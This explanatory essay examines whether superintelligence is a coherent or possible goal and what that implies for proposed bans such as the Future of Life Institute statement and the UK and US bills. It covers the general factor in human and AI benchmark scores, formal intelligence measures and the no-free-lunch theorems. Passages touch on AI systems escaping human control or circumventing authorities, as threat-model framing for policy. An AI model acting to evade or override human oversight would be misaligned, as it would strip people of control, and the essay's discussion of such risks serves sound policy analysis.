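# Claims that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, and what they imply for a ban

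## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and what do the sceptics deny?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that would greatly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies have said that they intend to build it, and since late 2025 a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to forbid it. Many opponents of a ban argue that it would do harm, above all to a country that slows down while its rivals do not. Others make the more basic objection that there is nothing to forbid, either because the word "superintelligence" has no clear meaning or because nobody could ever build the thing it describes. How much this objection weakens the case for a ban depends on which claim the critic is making, and critics sometimes make several at once.

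### From Good's machine to the Statement on Superintelligence

The idea is nearly as old as AI research. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, described it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that a machine that was "good enough" could design a better machine, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

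Six years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

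In the 1959 version, a machine only has to be good enough at design to start the explosion, which then produces superhuman ability. In the 1965 version, the superhuman machine comes first and causes the explosion. With this version, a person can accept that a machine might surpass everyone at everything and still doubt that its successors would improve at an accelerating rate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the modern term into wide use with his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This is slightly less demanding than Good's definition, which covered all intellectual activities. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how the intellect comes about or how large a margin counts as "greatly". Brundage (2015), reviewing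 the book for the journal *Futures*, paraphrased "greatly" as "vastly", and the definition gives no way to tell whether that is a stronger claim.

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg covered the launch in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement's single operative sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 70,000 people have since signed it.

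The preamble defines superintelligence as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), instead refers to outperforming all humans at "most cognitive tasks". Taken literally, the announcement's definition would include a system that beat everyone at six tasks in ten, which would fall well short of the preamble's definition.

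In September 2026, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill in the UK Parliament to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* attributes the bill to a draft by the non-profit ControlAI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced theirs in the US Congress on 23 and 24 September, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

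The Statement proposes a conditional ban, which would lapse once stated conditions were met. The US bill would ban superintelligence permanently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, said in the institute's announcement that the Statement's proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures. Some other signatories describe superintelligence in a way that would make the condition impossible to meet. The actor Stephen Fry said that it would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If that were part of the definition, there could never be a consensus that superintelligence was controllable, and the ban would be permanent. The preamble defines superintelligence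 only by its performance, which leaves open whether people could control it.

The Statement targets the "development" of superintelligence. Its supporters think a law that applied only to a finished superintelligence would come too late, so an effective ban has to cover attempts to build one. For this reason the UK bill also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources or inputs that someone could use to develop superintelligence.

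Andrea Miotti, the founder and head of ControlAI, is among the most uncompromising defenders of a ban. In the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, he argued that no technical method is in sight for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than people, and that governments could enforce an international prohibition because advanced AI depends on a narrow industrial base. One firm in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company builds the machines for making them, and satellites can spot the data centres. In September, he added in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the ban would not affect other AI work for defence and competitiveness, since superintelligence is "something else entirely". This last claim is the most open to challenge from the sceptics, because it assumes that someone can say where ordinary AI stops.

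### Four denials

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. This is the **incoherence claim**. If Kelly is right, the question of whether anyone can build a superintelligence has no answer, just as there is no heaviest colour. No system, however capable, would count as a superintelligence, though none would clearly fail to count.

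A critic who calls superintelligence impossible, by contrast, grants that the word means something. "The largest prime number" is a clear description, but Euclid proved that nothing fits it. A perpetual-motion machine is also easy to describe, but thermodynamics rules it out. The **claim of logical or physical impossibility** is that superintelligence, too, can be described but cannot exist. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend a version of this claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the brain and its body, and that mathematics cannot model such a system well enough for a computer to reproduce what it does. They conclude that machines cannot match human intelligence, and anything far above the human level would be out of reach for the same reason. But superintelligence is usually defined by performance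 on tasks, so an argument that a computer cannot reproduce a human mind counts against superintelligence only if no other kind of mechanism could do those tasks equally well.

The **claim of practical impossibility** is more modest. A road bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland would break no law of logic or physics, yet nobody will build one. Tim Dettmers, a researcher on efficient machine learning, makes this sort of case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at the human level across the board. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that the hardware gains behind recent progress are running out while each further improvement requires exponentially more resources. Unlike a mathematical proof, a claim of this kind depends on facts about chips, energy and money, and it can become false if those facts change.

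The remaining denial is the **no-explosion claim**. Its proponents accept, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is possible, but reject one route to it, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for such growth is weak, partly because good ideas become harder to find as research goes on. The claim is compatible with slow, expensive, human-led progress to superintelligence.

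A critic cannot consistently claim both that the word "superintelligence" is meaningless and that superintelligence is impossible. The critic can offer the second claim as a fallback in case the first fails, but any evidence that superintelligence is impossible is also evidence that the word has a meaning. The two kinds of impossibility claim are easier to combine, and if either is true, an intelligence explosion could not reach superintelligence. But proof that no explosion will happen would not show that superintelligence is impossible.

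People also confuse superhuman intelligence with infinite intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level, from an intelligence singularity, meaning infinite intelligence in finite time. He thinks the laws of physics probably forbid a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but adds that today's computers are very far from the physical limits. Showing that intelligence cannot grow without bound therefore refutes the singularity, but not the possibility of a system that beats every human at nearly everything.

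Hutter also repeats the philosopher David Chalmers's list of obstacles to a singularity. The obstacles differ in how strong an objection they are. "Limits in intelligence space" could amount to an impossibility claim if the limits lie close to the human level. "Diminishing returns" and "failure to takeoff" are reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. The list also includes "active prevention", which is what a ban would be, so expecting governments to stop superintelligence is not an objection to a ban.

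### Impossible and merely distant

All four denials differ from the claim that superintelligence is a long way off. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point was about when to start worrying, and it does not imply that hostile AI is impossible.

Failed forecasts have helped to blur the difference between being far off and being impossible. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) repeated his suggestion that people would build an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades", and proposed an association for dealing with the dangers. His timing was wrong, but that is only slight evidence that such a machine is impossible, since one that was possible but hard to build would also have failed to arrive by the year 2000.

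The UK government's position shows that someone can reject a ban without making any of these denials. In a written answer of 12 November 2025, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence and said that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Ten months later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill, and the government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

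If superintelligence is distant, the natural objection to a ban is that it comes too early. Defenders have replies to this, but those replies don't work against the claim that superintelligence is impossible. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, argued that Britain has regulated powerful technologies "before they fully materialised", and gave the standards for in vitro fertilisation in the 1990s as his example. But the first child conceived by that method was born in 1978, so Parliament was regulating something doctors already did, which weakens his example. Miotti gives a better reply. He thinks that within a few years better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could reduce the resources needed for superintelligence until nobody could monitor them. A government that waited until the danger was close might then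 be unable to enforce a ban.

### Three verdicts on a ban

Someone persuaded by one of the denials might call a ban harmless because it forbids only what will never happen, pointless because it prevents nothing, or ill-defined because nobody can tell what it forbids.

| Claim | Holder | What fails if the claim is true | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | Kelly | The ban's wording | Ill-defined |
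| Logically or physically impossible | Landgrebe and Smith | The ban's purpose | Pointless; harmless if the ban touches nothing else |
| Impossible in practice | Dettmers | The ban's purpose, for as long as the practical limits hold | The same, with less certainty |
| No intelligence explosion | Thorstad | Neither, by itself | None of the three |
| Distant | Ng | Neither; the timing is in question | None of the three; at most premature |

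If superintelligence is impossible, a ban on it would be pointless because it would prevent nothing, and it would be harmless as long as it restrained nothing else. A law against perpetual-motion machines would be both pointless and harmless, since it would be clear, prevent nothing and deprive inventors of nothing they could have had. A ban that also restricted precursors to superintelligence would limit work that laboratories actually do, and a critic who believes superintelligence is impossible could then say that the public loses something and gets nothing for it. The Statement's condition for lifting the ban would also be a problem. Scientists could hardly reach a consensus that developers will safely build something nobody can build, so a ban meant to be conditional would never lapse.

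If "superintelligence" has no meaning, a ban on it could go wrong in two ways, and Kelly's argument rules out neither. Courts might find that no system ever qualifies, so the law would have no effect. Or officials might decide for themselves what qualifies, which could put any developer at risk.

Critics can call a ban "ill-defined" without relying on the incoherence claim, though. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that AI already in use has the traits that the US bill would ban, by its sponsors' own account. This objection is about breadth, and even a clear definition can cover the wrong systems. The incoherence claim applies only to wording that relies on a comparison of intelligence. Legislators can avoid that comparison, as did the drafters of the UK bill, who defined their target by its capability to neutralise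 or circumvent human authorities.

The no-explosion claim doesn't undermine the ban's wording or its purpose. Neither the Statement's operative sentence nor its definition mentions an explosion, so the ban would cover a superintelligence that took forty years of ordinary engineering as well as one that took forty days. The claim does affect how urgent a ban is. If progress stays gradual, governments may have time to see superintelligence coming, and the case for legislating this year is weaker than it would be if Good were right about an explosion. Even that is uncertain, because Miotti's worry about enforcement depends only on cheaper chips and better algorithms, which steady progress would also bring. To argue against the ban's purpose, a critic would have to add that superintelligence can be reached only through an explosion. That would make it a claim that superintelligence is impossible,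 and the critic would have to show that every slower route fails too.

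## Is intelligence a single quantity, and does superintelligence need it to be?

The claim that superintelligence is incoherent usually starts from a largely correct premise but doesn't follow from it. The premise is that minds are good at different things, so intelligence has no single scale, though this is less true than its defenders think. They conclude that nobody can mark a point as "far above human", so a law against passing that point would forbid nothing in particular.

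### The argument from many dimensions

Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* criticizes a graph of the kind Bostrom draws in *Superintelligence*, with a small animal at one end, a genius further along and plenty of room beyond. Kelly says this treats intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness in decibels. He argues that science has no evidence that animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla can be ranked by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but its other abilities are weaker than ours. Calculators and search engines have similarly uneven abilities. He therefore calls the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

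Kelly also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, and that a device that does everything does nothing as well as a specialised one. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expects the same of artificial minds, writing that "no one entity will do all we do better".

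That forecast is hard to reconcile with the word "meaningless", because it makes sense only if we understand what an entity that did everything better would be like. Kelly also concedes that he could be wrong, puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity at "greater than zero", and compares the danger to an asteroid strike. Nobody can assign a probability to a meaningless claim. His essay claims both that the scale is incoherent and that the machines are impossible in practice. Only the claim about the scale could make a ban ill-defined.

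In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the machine-learning researcher François Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its builders had learned how to make a chess machine but very little about thought, and neither the machine nor the knowledge carried over to anything but similar board games. Developers can produce skill at a single task with enough hand-coded knowledge or training data. Chollet points out that even a lookup table, which matches each new situation to the nearest stored one, could master any video game if its makers could generate unlimited data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills over a stated range of tasks.

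Chollet's definition of intelligence includes a range of tasks, so he rejects any absolute scale with every possible mind on it. He still accepts comparisons with people, and recommends human tasks as the range because people don't yet know how to assess any other. He sees no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper limit, and writes that researchers may even build systems with "intelligence beyond that of humans".

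Chollet's definition would be an odd basis for a ban, because a system that had learned to outperform everyone at essentially everything through sheer volume of training might score poorly on efficiency and escape the law. The definition is usually tested with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles Chollet built to measure skill acquisition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle rather than intelligence in general.

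*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, takes the argument furthest. It argues that people are specialists too, and feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He is weak next to a good chess program, and such a program is not particularly hard to write. On this view, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputes the premise that people are not general.

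Goldfeder and colleagues then review well-known definitions of artificial general intelligence and reject each one as inconsistent, infeasible or impossible to assess. They propose instead "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

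This gives little support to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent. A machine that can learn to beat people at any human task is very nearly what the *Statement on Superintelligence* would prohibit. The main difference is that an SAI need not have all the skills at once. This exposes a narrow ambiguity in the Statement's wording, because a court would have to decide whether a system that could learn to outperform every surgeon by next week "can" outperform them today.

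The paper's case for specialisation doesn't count against superintelligence either. It argues that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will probably lose to a protein specialist at proteins and to a laundry specialist at laundry. Even if so, a superintelligence only has to beat people, not other machines, and if even Carlsen is poor at chess by any objective standard, that bar is lower than people tend to think. The paper also allows that engineers could combine specialists into a larger system, and it cites models that route each query to a specialised part of themselves. This makes Kelly's remark about machines as a class less reassuring. Combining a crane with a racing car makes both worse, but software specialists can sit behind one interface without interfering with each other.

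### What correlated test scores show about people

Kelly's picture of many separate faculties leaves out one of the most robust findings in psychology. People with good vocabularies also tend to have better memories, better spatial skills and quicker reactions to simple problems. Almost every pair of mental tests correlates positively, a pattern that Charles Spearman reported in 1904 and psychologists now call the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between tests as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The single number per person that best reproduces all of that person's scores, called the general factor or *g*, accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores.

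Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the general factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95, so *g* is not an artefact of one set of questions. Krakauer also notes that *g* predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. Calling one person smarter than another therefore means something, even though *g* leaves out more than half of the variation.

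The factor doesn't prove that people have a single capacity that causes the correlations. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity from that causal hypothesis, and several theories accept the regularity but reject the hypothesis. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that every test draws on a sample of many small mental processes. If there were 100 independent processes of equal importance and each test used 50 of them, picked at random, two tests would share about 25. Their scores would then correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the figure for real people, even though no general capacity existed. Another theory holds that abilities start out separate and help each other grow during childhood.

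*g* also doesn't provide the ladder that Kelly attacks, because it describes differences among test-takers of the same kind. Researchers have reported a *g* factor in mice, dogs, deer and orangutans. It may show which dogs are cleverer than others, but it can't rank dogs against people. Chollet makes the same point with physical fitness. If a group of people are tested on sprinting, marathon running, swimming and throwing basketballs, their results will correlate and a "physical *g*" will emerge, but this doesn't imply that a very fit person could cope on the surface of Venus.

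### One large factor in AI scores, and a small one

Researchers have repeated the exercise on AI models, replacing mental tests with benchmarks, the field's standard tests. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. Both figures are well above those for humans.

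Some of that excess is due to the tests. Nine of the 12 came from one large battery of exam-style questions, and none measured spatial ability. Models also don't tire, so researchers can give them very long tests, which yield more reliable scores and therefore higher correlations. On the six shortest tests the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The researchers read this as evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

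A more varied set of tests gives a weaker factor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the main patterns in the underlying scores. The largest component captured about half the variance, and all the main benchmarks counted positively towards it. The next component barely stood out from random noise. Models that score high on this second component do well at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own with software tools, and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

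A large general factor can arise without any general ability. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations even between unrelated skills. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

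The best recent check is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which used a leaderboard captured on 6 July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the total variance. In a related analysis restricted to the variance that the benchmarks share, the leading factor accounted for 74.5 per cent. Its share fell by 14.9 percentage points when Zhu adjusted for release date, but it remained dominant, and the adjustment may have removed some real progress along with coincidence. Zhu also tried to predict each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others. Several factors predicted slightly better than one with linear methods, but worse with decision trees.

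Krakauer thinks the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024. That was when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to appear. He acknowledges that the later group, with only four models, is too small to establish anything. When he instead keeps the earlier models in the sample as he adds newer ones, the first component always explains at least 90 per cent of the variance.

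He also reports that once he removes the general factor from five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. This is mostly a result of the arithmetic, so it gives little support to Kelly's claim about trade-offs. All five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score, which leaves five remainders that must sum to roughly zero. If the remainders vary equally on every benchmark, their average correlation will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative. Hard mathematics goes with hard science, and school arithmetic goes with coding.

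Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce these data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for progress on each. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

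Kelly's argument requires not just a contingent world but separate abilities that trade off so sharply that no system can lead in all of them. The scores show the opposite, because models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the rest. The analyst at Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can train for, provided they can keep paying. Developers would reach superintelligence more directly in a deep world, but a contingent world doesn't rule it out.

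None of these studies scores people on the same scale as the models, so even a perfect general factor would only rank the models against each other. AI is most uneven when compared with people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes systems that are superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and that mix unusual insight with errors few people would make, sometimes within one domain. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments and reaches a conclusion close to Kelly's, that any reduction of this ability to a single linear quantity will be arbitrary. Even *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind Epoch's index, partly supports this view. It treats the single number as a modelling assumption and acknowledges that one model may beat another at coding and lose to it at understanding images.

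### A number for every mind

One could still insist on a scale and define it into existence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote in order to reject it, is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version gives an agent π the score

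Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple worlds count for most and complicated ones for little, but none drops out entirely.

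This measure is a scalar, so it would assign a number to an octopus, a chess program and a professor, and any two of them could be ranked. Nobody can calculate it, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for everything, but an uncomputable quantity can still be well defined. The more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in (the choice of reference machine).

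If only two environments existed, a maze and a card game, and their shortest programs in one language took 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that masters the maze and always loses at cards would score 0.125. A rival that collects half the reward in the maze and all of it at cards would score 0.094, so the maze specialist counts as more intelligent. In a different language, where the maze takes 5 bits and the card game 3, the same specialist would score 0.031 and the same rival 0.141, which reverses their ranking.

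In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any agent a computer can run, however foolish, some reference machine places it as near the top of the scale as one likes. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal of a rational agent, can score near the bottom if it is designed using one reference machine and tested using certain others. Nothing about the agents or the world determines which machine is correct, and Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is subjective. Hutter had already distinguished "numerical" intelligence, a score such as IQ, from the "real" kind that people recognise intuitively.

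Kelly is therefore right that there is no natural ladder. A mathematician can build one, but has to choose the rungs.

### Beating everyone without a scale

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses a baseball example to show that superintelligence doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Playing centre field takes several distinct skills, including running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting with power. The writer is still certain that every major-league centre fielder is vastly better than he is, because each of them beats him at every skill. In this sense, one system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

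Take three tasks, with invented scores. The best human score on each may belong to a different person.

| Task | Best human | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems proved, out of 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Illnesses diagnosed correctly, out of 100 | 80 | 92 | 96 |
| Negotiations won, out of 20 | 10 | 15 | 4 |

System A beats the best mathematician, the best diagnostician and the best negotiator, so it beats everyone at all three tasks. This comparison doesn't require converting theorems and diagnoses into a common unit. "Greatly" outperforming people also requires a margin, but each task can have its own. For diagnosis, the margin could be at most half as many errors as the best doctor, which A meets with 8 errors to the doctor's 20. The only practical problem is that some tests are too easy to show a large margin. If the best person scores 58 out of 60, no system can score much higher.

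The problem Kelly describes is real for System B, which is better than anyone at theorems and diagnosis but much worse than the best human at negotiation. To say whether B is smarter than people overall, we need a common unit and a set of weights. Suppose we divide each of B's scores by the best human score, which gives 1.5 for theorems, 1.2 for diagnosis and 0.4 for negotiation. If the three tasks count equally, B averages 1.03, slightly above the human level. If negotiation counts for half and the others for a quarter each, B averages 0.88, which is below it. The result also depends on the unit. B scores 1.2 on diagnosis if we count correct diagnoses, but it would score 5 if we compared mistakes, because it makes a fifth as many as the best doctor. Both measures are defensible, and no experiment would settle which to use.

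System A doesn't have this problem. Its ratios are 1.25, 1.15 and 1.5, so any weighted average of them is above 1. But ranking A against B still requires weights, because B does better on two tasks and A on one. So a superintelligence could exist even if the question of which of two systems is more intelligent often has no answer.

The example depends on which tasks are listed. If we add a fourth, such as telling whether a witness is lying, and System A does worse at it than an experienced detective, A no longer dominates. The Statement's phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks" allows a few exceptions, but the number of exceptions depends on how finely tasks are divided. If negotiation is split into forty kinds of deal, System B's one failure becomes forty. A reader who commented under the Princeton post identified this weakness, noting that we know the component skills of playing centre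 field and asking whether we understand the components of intelligence as well.

The list of tasks a superintelligence must excel at gives absurd results if it is too short or too long. With one item on the list, AI Myths points out in *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a pocket calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic, and a dog might qualify for catching drug smugglers. At the other extreme, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all environments a computer could simulate, because for any agent one can write an environment that rewards exactly what it would do and punishes every departure. A superintelligence that had to win in every conceivable environment would be impossible, but by that standard no agent could be better than even one that does nothing.

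A usable list of tasks lies in between, as Chollet's advice to judge machines on human tasks suggests. It would contain work that people do and care about, at an agreed level of detail. Goldfeder and colleagues object that an evaluator would then have to test an ever-growing set of tasks, which is a fair complaint about how much testing this would require. But their own definition also leaves open which tasks count, since it refers to tasks with "utility" without defining utility. Drawing up the list requires a choice, as setting a speed limit does. The word "superintelligence" has borderline cases but is still meaningful, and how well legislators can write the list into a statute is a question of drafting.

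Today's AI systems resemble B far more than A, so it makes sense to say, as Kelly would, that whether they are "smarter than humans" has no overall answer. According to Princeton CITP, machines would pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, with no single moment of overtaking. This creates a problem for a ban even if superintelligence is a coherent idea. A ban on systems that outperform humans at essentially all tasks would apply only once the last few human advantages had gone, and a system may become dangerous well before then, for example if it is brilliant at hacking but still poor at poetry.

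### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Kelly that intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on one dimension. But their main point is that intelligence is the wrong property to study. They think power matters instead, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically almost identical to people of the Stone Age, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. By that standard, modern people are already superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI may continue to add to human power if people keep control of it, and they favor policies that make society resilient over policies that restrict who may build AI.

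Someone who wants a ban could accept their change of vocabulary without drawing their conclusion, and forbid systems with the power to override governments, which is roughly what the UK bill does. Such a ban would still make sense if Kelly were entirely right, and it could cover a lopsided system like B if B's abilities were the dangerous ones.

Power isn't a single quantity either. Military, economic and persuasive power don't always go together, so a ranking that combined them would need weights, as a ranking of minds does. A threshold for one kind of power avoids the weights, as a threshold for one task does, but power still depends on circumstances outside the machine. A sceptical opinion column in ITWeb, a technology news site, argues that an unreliable AI system with access, authority and too little oversight can do major harm without being superintelligent. Conversely, the most capable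 system in the world would have almost no power if it ran on a computer connected to nothing and nobody consulted it. To know before training whether a new model would break a law about power, a developer would have to forecast both what the model could do and what other people would later connect it to.

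## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general problem solver?

The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out a machine that is good at everything, although some critics think they do. The theorems are sound, and they prove that all methods of learning, and all methods of searching for the best option, do equally well when we average their results over every possible problem. If this left no room for a general problem solver, superintelligence might be impossible in the way that a largest prime number is, and a ban on it would be pointless.

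### Three berries and eight worlds

Suppose there are three kinds of berry, and each is either edible or not. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds, each of which is a function from kinds of berry to yes/no labels. A learner finds out the labels of the first two kinds and has to guess the third.

One learner, the extrapolator, guesses that the third berry will match the first two if they agree, and guesses yes if they don't. Another, the contrarian, always guesses the opposite of what the extrapolator guesses.

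| Labels seen | Worlds that remain | Extrapolator's guess | Contrarian's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes-yes-yes or yes-yes-no | yes | no |
| yes, no | yes-no-yes or yes-no-no | yes | no |
| no, yes | no-yes-yes or no-yes-no | yes | no |
| no, no | no-no-yes or no-no-no | no | yes |

In every row, the third berry's label differs between the two remaining worlds, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. Each learner is therefore right in four of the eight worlds. The same is true of all 16 possible rules for turning two labels into a guess, and tossing a coin does just as well on average.

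Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version in which someone predicts each morning, from the previous days alone, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting them. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. All the rules therefore have the same average and the same spread of good and bad results.

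### The two theorems

David Wolpert published the theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published the one for optimisation in 1997. Wolpert restates both in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

The first is about supervised learning, in which a learner gets examples with the right answers attached and has to work out the answers for new cases. Let X be a finite set of inputs and Y a finite set of labels. The target f is the true relation between them. A learning algorithm A is any rule that turns a set d of labelled examples into an estimate of the whole of f. Let Φ be the expected error of that estimate on inputs that don't appear in d. If every possible target is equally likely, then for any two algorithms A and B

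E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

where E(Φ | d, A) is the average value of Φ once the learner has seen d. For the berries, both sides equal one half.

Besides assuming that all targets are equally likely, the theorem requires that learners be scored only on unseen inputs, so they get no credit for remembering what they have already seen. It also applies only to some ways of scoring mistakes, including counting right and wrong answers.

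The theorem for optimisation is about search. Here f gives a value to each point in X, as a map gives a height to each place, and the searcher wants to find, say, a very low point. A search algorithm picks each new point on the basis of the points it has already tried and the values it found there. After m points, Φ is any score that depends only on the values found. Then

Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, B)

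where the sum runs over every possible function from X to Y, so again all problems have equal weight. X and Y are finite, and the algorithm never gets credit for revisiting a point. Time spent thinking between one point and the next costs nothing.

It follows that a searcher who looks for the lowest valley by walking uphill does as well, on average, as one who walks downhill. This sounds absurd because we imagine real hills, where the height of one place is a good clue to the height of the next. In nearly all the landscapes the theorems average over, the heights of neighbouring places are unrelated.

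### LeCun, Hassabis and the count of possible functions

François Chollet cited the theorem in a 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion. More recently, Goldfeder and colleagues have used it to reject any definition of artificial general intelligence that covers every computable task. They argue that no single method works best on every problem, so a system that fits the definition isn't feasible. They add that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each one. This second argument depends on there being infinitely many tasks with little in common. People do a large but finite number of tasks, and a system that has learned to read can use that skill in both law and medicine.

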